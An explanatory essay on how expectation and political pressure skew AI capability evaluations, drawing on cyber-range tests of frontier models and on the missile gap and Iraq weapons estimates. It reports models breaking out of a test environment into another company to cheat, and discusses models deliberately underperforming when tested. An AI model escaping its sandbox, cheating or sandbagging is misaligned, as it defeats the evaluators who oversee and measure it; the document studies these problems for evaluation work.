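# Bias and political pressure in AI capability evaluations

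## From a test result to a conclusion about a model

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as break into a company's network or guide a novice through a laboratory protocol. It differs from an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model tends to behave. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the difference with a model that obediently helps a criminal, which is dangerous without being misaligned.

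Developers need capability tests because a model's abilities emerge during training and are not written in by hand. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers can learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes doesn't reveal it. A test produces a number or a log of events. People then draw a conclusion from it, such as "below the threshold" or "eight months behind", and this conclusion is what a minister or chief executive reads. The people who draw it have expectations about the result, and often their employer or a government would prefer one answer. Researchers who study bias in capability evaluations examine how far these expectations and preferences change the conclusion, whether towards alarm or reassurance.

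### Who does the testing

The companies that build the models do much of the testing themselves. They have the fullest access to the models, but they also have a product to sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that relies on these tests and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. A developer reports its results in a system card, the report it publishes with a model.

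Governments also test AI models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and often receives models before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers its expertise to help develop common standards and says it does not want to mandate requirements. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates frontier models in partnership with American companies and drafts voluntary guidance. Outside government, the research non-profit METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and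 the security firm Irregular tests models for hacking ability.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued for outside evaluators because they can check a company's claims without sharing its conflict of interest. AISI added that the science of evaluation was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

Developers use conclusions about a model to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. Governments use them to warn the public, and officials who restrict exports of AI chips want to know how far foreign models trail. AISI reported that on hacking tasks, the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

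### One test, from task to decision

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to attack.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier range with a 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, so AISI spent five months building a hardened one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture, and nobody planted a route to the target. A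 model starts on a machine with network access and no credentials, and has to recover the research domain administrator's password hash, a scrambled but reusable form of the password.

Choosing this task involved judging that success at it has some bearing on real-world danger. The simulated company has no security team watching for alarms, no cloud services and no real users, and AISI switched off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. Those gaps make the attack easier than a real one. But the network also lacks the neglected old machines found in most organisations, and the NCSC thinks it may be more secure than many of theirs. Nobody can tell from a success rate how to weigh these differences against each other.

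Next, testers use prompts, tools, budget and further training to bring out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. For Zero Energy, the testers had OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled and gave the models the objective without hints. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. AISI acknowledged that the results could improve with a bigger budget, a human steering the model, or better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). Somebody has to decide how much elicitation is enough, and that depends on how hard a real attacker would try.

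Scoring can require judgment even when the model either produces the right hash or does not. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But a misconfigured router had let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal servers without first breaking through the outer machines. AISI disclosed the misconfiguration and counted the runs as successes, though a stricter scorer might have voided them.

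The result can be interpreted only by comparison. It differs clearly from GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it is harder to judge against a capability threshold. OpenAI places a model at its Critical cyber threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and it has since rated both Astra models Critical. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion. Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, written in September about different tests, found that the capabilities it observed did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI can both be right, because "hardened" has no agreed measure.

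AISI's summary, which others will repeat, is that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Nearly every adjective there limits the claim. AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That holds for an attacker who starts where the models started, but the router fault leaves the floor unknown for one who starts outside the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

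Official guidance is thinnest at this stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces CAISI's draft guidance of January 2026, covers how to set objectives, run evaluations, and analyze and report the results. But the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpreting results and building new evaluations.

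Finally, test results inform decisions. The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, to patch exposed systems within hours and to take unpatchable old ones offline. It conceded that none of this advice was new, but the test affected how urgent it was. OpenAI had already trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of those in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. How many legitimate users a company should turn away to stop one attacker is a question about values that better measurement would not answer.

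### Why "not found" needs more argument than "found"

One clean run in which a model takes over a network shows that it can, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten runs in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so a model could easily have the ability and still fail ten honestly conducted runs.

More runs would fix that, but they would not fix weak elicitation. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million tokens could have recorded a thousand failures without learning whether a model could finish it on a larger budget. In the same study, about 8 per cent of AISI's narrower hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.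 When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 80 per cent reliability) rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that bigger compute budgets also produced large gains outside hacking, in mathematics, expert knowledge and terminal-based computer tasks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed cap can understate capability more with each generation.

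AISI was appropriately cautious about a second range, Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview failed in April. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the first version had the ability, since further training may have added it. But if AISI had concluded in April that the model could not carry out such attacks, that conclusion might soon have been out of date.

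A rule-out argument uses test results to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart set out what such an argument has to assume. To apply it to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, evaluators would have to assume that they have thought of every way the model could do serious harm by hacking, that any model able to do that harm could also solve Zero Energy, and that their testing brought out the model's full ability. If any of these assumptions is false, the test results don't support the conclusion.

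Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify the last premise for misuse if they get better access than the public does, such as a model without safety training and the right to train it further. They see no way at present to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, because testers would need to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might underperform on purpose. A low score is better evidence of a real limit when the model stops improving within the usual budget, as every model AISI tested did on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or time can produce an apparent plateau.

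Concluding that a model has a capability also requires assumptions. The model may have seen the answers or stolen them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Testers can also inflate a score by tuning prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test. An evaluator can look for these faults in the records of the runs, whereas concluding that a model lacks a capability depends on assumptions about prompts and tools that nobody has tried. A success therefore usually distinguishes between the rival hypotheses better than a failure does, which intelligence analysts call having more "diagnosticity".

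### How conclusions go wrong

Some error is random. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and its newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, a gap of at least three successes would still appear in about one comparison in four. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which is a further reason to believe it improved. NIST has published statistical methods for describing random error, tried on 22 models and three benchmarks.

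Systematic error shifts every repetition of a test in the same direction, so running the test more often makes the result more precise but no more accurate. AISI estimates the trend in models' hacking ability with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what current models can do. It keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over the years. The cap also makes progress look slower. For models of the past year, the fitted trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens.

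Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or checking evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI then reported that one had, so its expectation did not decide its conclusion. If every run had failed, though, testers who expected failure might have published without checking whether the range was broken, whereas a surprising success would have led them to check the logs.

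Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion that somebody wants, whether or not they believed it beforehand. For example, a manager who needs a "below the threshold" result before a launch might accept the first set of runs that supports it and order a repeat of any that do not. Politicization is changing an assessment, its question or its publication to suit a policy or political interest. A ministry that held back an accurate report because it embarrassed the minister would be politicizing the assessment, even if it changed none of the figures.

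Incentives, interference and changed conclusions each need separate evidence. Proving that pressure changed a conclusion requires knowing what the evaluators would otherwise have concluded, for instance from an earlier draft. A suppressed report or a narrowed question proves interference with what the public learns, but the evaluators' judgement may not have changed. A commercial or political interest in the answer is an incentive, and doesn't prove that anyone interfered or that a conclusion changed.

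### What each mistake costs

When evaluators understate a danger, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs, and defenders may start their work too late. Testing also becomes less safe, because people who underestimate a model are likely to build too weak a container for it.

Overstating a model's danger also does harm. Defenders use the same hacking skills as attackers to find and repair flaws. CSIS cites AI systems in a US government competition that found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches, and it argues against restricting such models so tightly that attackers get them first. False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics reply, according to the research organisation Epoch AI,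 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. The benchmark comparison is the stronger argument, because a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence of what either model could do in the hands of a determined attacker.

Because of these drawbacks, knowing that negative results are weak evidence does not settle how to respond to them. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its argument for ruling out a danger. They acknowledge that many of those assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so the rule could stop many harmless models along with the dangerous ones. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how bad the missed danger would be.

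Evidence about biological risk can be misread to overstate or understate the danger. In one study CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The first result doesn't prove that novices can now make viruses, because writing a protocol is very different from carrying it out. Nor does the trial rule out that models help with laboratory work, since it only failed to find a significant difference and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

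## What intelligence failures show about expectation and pressure

Governments were estimating hidden weapons long before anyone tested AI models, and they have since declassified many of the estimates, so historians can compare them with what the other side had. Two American mistakes are especially well documented. In the late 1950s US intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles that never appeared, and in 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Both times analysts had little direct evidence, and the politicians who read their work cared a great deal about the answer.

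### How an honest analyst goes wrong

Expectation can mislead analysts even when nobody pressures them. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, applying cognitive psychology to judging incomplete and ambiguous information. The opening chapter, *Thinking About Thinking*, starts from the finding that people are not conscious of most of what happens in their own minds. Analysts who examine their own thinking and find no bias therefore have little evidence that they are unbiased.

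Heuer describes an experiment in which psychologists gradually brought blurred photographs into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognise it than people who started with a clearer one, because they had formed an early guess and held on to it as the evidence against it improved. An analyst who has followed a weapons programme since its first ambiguous signs is in the same position, and a newcomer may understand the evidence sooner.

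More information doesn't reliably improve judgment. In another study in Heuer's book, eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted results using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about each race. On average their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence kept rising. A very long system card could likewise make its readers more confident without making them more accurate.

Heuer's explanation is that people fit new information to the picture they already have. Each ambiguous report is consistent with their existing belief, so the belief feels better supported, even though the report may be equally consistent with a rival belief they never considered. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer therefore asks analysts to judge each item's diagnosticity, or how well it distinguishes between hypotheses. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is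 ill but does little to help a doctor decide which illness the patient has.

Starting with an expectation is reasonable. Someone who has good reasons to think a model is harmless should need more evidence to change their mind than someone who has none. The mistake is to use the expectation again to interpret an ambiguous result, and then count that result as independent support for it.

### What a low score is worth

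Diagnosticity has a simple measure. Let H be the hypothesis that a model is over a capability threshold, and let E be the evidence, in this case a low test score. The likelihood ratio is:

P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The numerator is the probability of a low score if the model is over the threshold, and the denominator is the probability of a low score if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H after the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

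As an invented example, suppose evaluators think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model is over the danger threshold. A harmless model would score low 90 per cent of the time. Because their elicitation is weak, a dangerous model would also score low 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so a low score would change the odds of danger from 30 to 70 to 20 to 70. This would cut the probability of danger from 30 per cent to only 22 per cent.

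Now suppose that, with strong elicitation, a dangerous model would score low only 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.11, and the same low score reduces the probability that the model is dangerous from 30 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

| Elicitation | Chance that a dangerous model scores low | Likelihood ratio of a low score | Probability of danger after a low score | Probability of danger after a high score |
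|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 0.67 | 22% | 63% |
| Strong | 10% | 0.11 | 4.5% | 79% |

Evaluators can observe the score, but in practice they have to estimate the 60 or the 10 per cent from how good they think their prompts and tools are, because measuring it would take a supply of models already known to be dangerous. Expectation and pressure can influence this estimate more than any other part of the evaluation. An evaluator who hopes the model is harmless can get from 22 per cent to 4.5 per cent without altering any results, just by believing that the elicitation was strong.

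Repeating the weak test does not help either. Someone who treated ten low scores as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 0.67 ten times and end up with a probability below 1 per cent. But if one missing tool explains all ten low scores, they provide no more evidence than one, and the probability should still be 22 per cent.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that earlier American estimates had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After what he calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", the intelligence agencies moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they forecast up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but the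 actual number that year was four.

American analysts knew a lot about the missile itself. Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the national estimates. In a briefing note of February 1961, preserved in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), he was confident that the agencies had detected virtually every successful Soviet test and could work out the missile's range and guidance. But he called the evidence on how many missiles the Soviets were building and deploying "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the agencies had no choice because the threat was so serious. According to a 1968 CIA review in the same file, American defence planners also needed figures.

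Without photographs of launch sites, the agencies estimated the size of the Soviet missile force partly from what they thought the Soviets wanted. In their estimate of February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need for various strategic purposes, and used those calculations to help judge how many the Soviets would build. They estimated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, but doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for so many. They assumed a smaller goal, a "substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability", and concluded that the Soviet programme would provide 140 to 200 by that date.

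The lack of photographs had little effect on the forecast. A declassified memoir published by the Defense Department describes a study group set up to review all of the Air Force's evidence of missile sites. In April 1960 the group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. Yet the forecast for mid-1961 had changed little by the presidential election in November. The estimators had decided that they could not rule out deployment just because they lacked firm evidence of it.

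They were partly right. American cameras had covered only part of a vast country, so failing to find missile sites was weak evidence that there were none. A failed test run is likewise weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But weak evidence should have led to a wide range of estimates, from a handful of missiles to several hundred. The agencies' range started at 140, which was 35 times the true figure.

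Soviet ICBM testing stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the engineers had run into problems, whereas the Air Force thought the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it rapidly. The pause alone could not settle the disagreement because it was consistent with both explanations. Analysts did not agree that it had been a sign of trouble until 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country.

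Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, gave another example at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In the mid-1950s the agencies had expected about 500 Soviet heavy bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be producing nearly that many, other analysts decided Moscow must have switched to missiles and forecast 500 of those. Kaplan thinks CIA analysts were later slow to accept very low missile numbers because a force of a dozen could not carry out a surprise attack, so accepting the number would have meant giving up their view of Soviet intentions.

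#### How much the Air Force's interests explain

The Air Force gained from high estimates, since more Soviet missiles strengthened the case for American missiles and bombers. It also gave the highest forecasts. In the February 1960 estimate, it predicted 640 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963, while the majority predicted 350 to 450. But its figure of 185 for mid-1961 was within the majority's range. An interest in the Air Force's budget can't explain why every other agency was also wrong by a factor of at least 35. The lower forecasts weren't disinterested either, because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

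In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann accepts that the Air Force benefited from inflated estimates but thinks it is hard to draw firm conclusions about its motives. That seems right, because the forecasts are consistent both with the Air Force's clear incentive and with a sincere belief that the Soviets were seeking superiority, which is the reason the Air Force gave in its dissent.

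By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the other agencies to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. The Air Force still estimated about 50. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The aggression might have reflected such a capability, but a weak country that wanted to seem strong would also have acted aggressively. Thielmann quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev explaining to his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power". *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reported that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, at one complex.

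British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence and made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, but they did relatively poorly on medium-range missiles for most of the period. Their different assumptions happened to suit the first problem and not the second, so their success with ICBMs does not prove that they were less biased in general.

Some people thought the pressure was to understate the threat rather than exaggerate it. Phillips (1960), in *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says*, reported Senator Stuart Symington's charge that the Eisenhower administration had lowered its estimates of Soviet missiles so that it could spend less on defence. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the figures were lower because earlier estimates had covered what the Soviets could build, while the new one covered what they probably would build. Symington, a possible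 presidential candidate, had a political interest in the dispute. Whatever the administration's motives, the lower figures were more accurate, though still far too high, so evidence that somebody wanted a lower estimate does not show that the estimate was too low.

Threat estimates were too high during the missile gap, but in the 1960s, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, estimators tended to underestimate future Soviet forces. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that people kept repeating a "myth of invariable overestimation" long after the error had changed direction. Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that the agencies had overestimated for about three years and underestimated for much longer.

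### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, US senators asked for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons. Intelligence agencies wrote it in under three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

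Much of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, made of a high-strength alloy, and CIA analysts believed they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. But centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the specialists, and the inspectors later agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

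Much of the evidence about the tubes did little to show whether they were meant for rockets or centrifuges. Both can use a strong alloy. Iraq hid its purchases, but United Nations sanctions banned it from buying such tubes for any purpose, so it would have hidden them either way. The dimensions were more informative, because they matched a rocket that Iraq already made. CIA analysts replied that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than a rocket would need. If true, that would have been good evidence for centrifuges, but investigators later noted that a comparable American rocket had similar specifications.

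The Department of Energy saw the main problem with the case and rejected the tubes as evidence, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its analysts had other reasons, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, but these were ambiguous too. Saddam Hussein had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, and almost everyone expected him to be doing so again.

#### The dispute over political pressure

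In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee reported unanimously that policymakers had not pressed analysts to politicize the intelligence. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, reached the same conclusion in March 2005. It found no evidence of politicization, even under a broad definition that included any "unprofessional manipulation of information and judgments" by intelligence officers. The website for Douglas Feith's memoir, War and Decision, quotes both findings with approval. Feith ran policy at the Pentagon before the war, so he had a personal interest in the findings, but he reports them accurately.

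The commission's findings are limited because it relied heavily on analysts' own statements that pressure had not altered their judgments. The analysts may well have been honest, but if Heuer is right that people can't observe most of their own thinking, they could not reliably tell whether pressure had affected them. The commission conceded that the analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. It also had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence.

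In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) agrees with the inquiries that pressure was not the main cause. He argues that the analysts' conclusions were wrong but plausible, given what Saddam had done before. He points out that foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, believed much the same thing. If pressure had been decisive, it should also have worked on the supposed link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, where it was heavier, but American analysts resisted the administration on that question.

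Jervis thinks that motives mattered, but he gives more weight to expectations. In his book, he writes that "what people saw in the evidence was strongly influenced by their expectations and needs" (quoted in Shepherd Express' *Why Intelligence Fails*).

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, thinks pressure mattered more. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) compares how the American and British governments treated intelligence before the war. It argues that leaders who commit to a controversial policy have strong reasons to make intelligence agencies support it in public. According to a summary of Rovner's later book, *Fixing the Facts*, pressure from the Bush administration contributed to the flawed intelligence on Iraq. Rovner thinks the important change was in how certain analysts sounded. They had long suspected that Iraq had weapons,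 but during 2002 they stopped expressing much doubt. By then, Vice President Dick Cheney had said in a public statement in August that there was no doubt.

Foreign services held the same belief, which is good evidence for Jervis, but it is weaker than it seems because some of them shared sources with the Americans. Curveball, the most notorious informant on biological weapons, talked to German intelligence, which passed his claims to Washington. The shared belief also doesn't explain why the Americans expressed it so confidently. A reader can accept both Jervis's explanation of the belief and Rovner's explanation of the confidence. Jervis and Rovner would still disagree about how much the second matters, and that is hard to settle because nobody can observe what the same analysts would have written in 2002 for a government that wasn't planning a war.

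A change in what the public was told is much easier to establish. In October 2002 the CIA released an unclassified paper based on the estimate, but left out many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked conclusions as opinions. The paper said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

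Neither version necessarily affected the decision to invade. The blog post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* notes that Bush and his national security adviser Condoleezza Rice had not read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it.

### The forms that pressure takes

Policy demand includes both what decision-makers want assessed and the conclusions they want. Rovner distinguishes direct from indirect politicization. Richard Betts (*Enemies of Intelligence*, 2007) also considers bias that comes from the analysts themselves. Together with how politicians use finished estimates, their accounts cover five forms of pressure, which leave very different amounts of evidence.

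A direct order is the easiest kind of pressure to prove. In 1969 the Nixon administration was arguing for missile defences because the Soviets might be seeking the ability to win a nuclear war with a first strike. A draft national intelligence estimate called this highly unlikely. An aide to the defence secretary complained that it contradicted the secretary's public position, and Richard Helms, the CIA director, deleted the passage. The State Department restored the judgment in a footnote. Historians have both the draft and the final version, so they can show that the conclusion changed and why.

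Indirect signals are harder to trace. Rovner describes them as tacit messages about which way leaders want an estimate to move. Cheney's speech of August 2002 could have acted as one, whether or not he meant it to. Leaders act responsibly when they ask analysts to recheck their work, but repeated requests can put indirect pressure on analysts if they only concern unwelcome findings.

Analysts who can guess which conclusion will cause trouble may soften it without being told to. If they censor themselves before anyone sees a draft, there is no earlier version to compare with the final one. Pressure from colleagues can have the same effect as pressure from superiors. In April 1950 the CIA judged that Soviet leaders would not necessarily attack even if they acquired 200 atomic bombs. The military intelligence offices and the State Department dissented. Two months later, Garthoff writes, the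 CIA abandoned the judgment "under pressure". The Korean War had not yet started, so it can't explain the reversal.

Decision-makers can also influence the answer by choosing the question. Gates distinguished between what the Soviets could build and what they probably would build. Both questions were reasonable, but the first gave much higher numbers. Similarly, a government evaluator such as CAISI can accurately answer a question that somebody chose because the answer would be useful.

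Selective publication changes what other people learn about the analysts' conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles* that during the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy received a detailed intelligence briefing that covered the missile gap. Thielmann cites research finding that Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to the administration's. Rovner would call this cherry-picking, which he treats as a kind of neglect because a leader who takes only the supporting parts of an estimate has ignored the rest.

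Rovner also asks why leaders would change an estimate they are free to ignore. He answers that intelligence agencies' support is unusually persuasive, because they hold secrets and the public assumes they know things nobody else does. AI evaluators have some of the same authority, because few outsiders can test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. A company or minister who can cite such a test has an advantage in any argument about the model.

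The pressure can favour either good news or bad news. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, which summarises an article by Jervis, gives the example of the CIA telling President Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did. This was reassuring but unwelcome, because it weakened the argument for the war. The policy a leader has already defended in public is a better guide to the direction of pressure than whether the news is good or bad.

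#### Why evaluators can't simply keep their distance

Betts argues that intelligence must be relevant to policy to be worth producing, and that relevance brings some pressure. Analysts who never discuss what decision-makers care about will be free from interference, but nobody will read them. Rovner also warns that leaders can lose faith in intelligence, making it almost irrelevant to their decisions. Kent's note on Soviet missiles illustrates the problem. His evidence did not support a number, but planners had to decide how many missiles to build and would have used some number whether or not he supplied one.

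Political demand can even improve an estimate. In 1959, the CIA scheduled three major estimates because the White House and Congress were worried about Soviet missiles. An internal CIA history (1975) credits these estimates with realistically forecasting when deployment would begin, and with shifting attention from the total number of missiles to the number of launchers, which mattered more militarily. Political interest determined the subject and timing of the estimates. Some of the resulting work was better than earlier work, although the same effort also produced the forecast of 140 to 200.

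Distance between analysts and leaders also fails when the two already agree. Rovner uses "excessive harmony" to describe cases in which analysts won't challenge leaders' beliefs and leaders won't criticise analysts' conclusions. Nobody applies pressure in these cases, so an inquiry into pressure will find none. An AI company whose evaluators and executives share the same view of their model could have this problem without anyone behaving improperly. Researchers have since tested remedies such as stating probabilities as numbers, scoring analysts for accuracy and assigning people to challenge a draft.

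### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that evaluators can test a model again. In 1960 American analysts had to wait for satellites to get a better view of the Soviet missile force, and inspectors could search Iraq freely only after the invasion. An AI evaluator who suspects that a low score came from weak elicitation can increase the token budget, add tools and rerun the test on the same saved model. A different team can repeat the work. In the invented example, they can try to reduce the 60 per cent to 10 per cent and then see whether the score stays low.

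A developer can stop outside evaluators from doing this, though, by refusing access, withdrawing an old version or forbidding further training. The evaluators are then closer to Kent's position. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can download and test it.

Retesting a model also can't show that evaluators have found all its capabilities. Once analysts had good enough photographs, they could count the four Soviet launchers and say who had been right. Evaluators have no equivalent of those photographs, and a better method next year may reveal something that this year's tests missed.

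Deception may also work differently. Tim Naftali, a historian at the JFK Library event, described how the Soviets tried to look stronger than they were at a 1955 air show by flying the same bombers over it in a loop so that foreign observers would count them repeatedly. The worry about AI models is usually the opposite, that a model might recognise a test and underperform. In both cases the evidence comes partly from the subject being assessed, but an evaluator can examine a model's internal workings and vary the test thousands of times, which intelligence analysts could not do with the Soviet leadership.

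These histories are a poor basis for estimating how often evaluators make mistakes, because historians write far more about failed estimates, such as those on the missile gap and Iraq, than about routine ones that turned out to be right. The cases show how such errors can happen, but not that AI evaluations are usually biased.

Retesting also helps little if the decision has already been made. American analysts corrected the missile gap estimate in 1961, before it had led to a war, but inspectors corrected the Iraq estimate after the invasion. A developer that publishes a model's weights because of a mistakenly low score can rerun the test the next day and discover the mistake, but it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

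## How the same results can support different conclusions

Even when evaluators can rerun a test, they still have to choose the tasks, the number of attempts, what counts as a success, and which comparison to report. Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible choices in running, scoring and analysing a test that lead to different results without anyone falsifying data. Evaluators can deliberately pick the analysis that gives the answer they want and defend every step, or they can reach the same answer out of habit, without preferring it.

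### Tasks, attempts and summaries

The choice of tasks alone can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for the model, gives results for two versions of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the original version, Astra scored 100 per cent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. OpenAI built the second version from flaws of the previous three months because models might have seen the original flaws in training. On that version, Astra scored 39 per cent and Sol scored 5.5 per cent.

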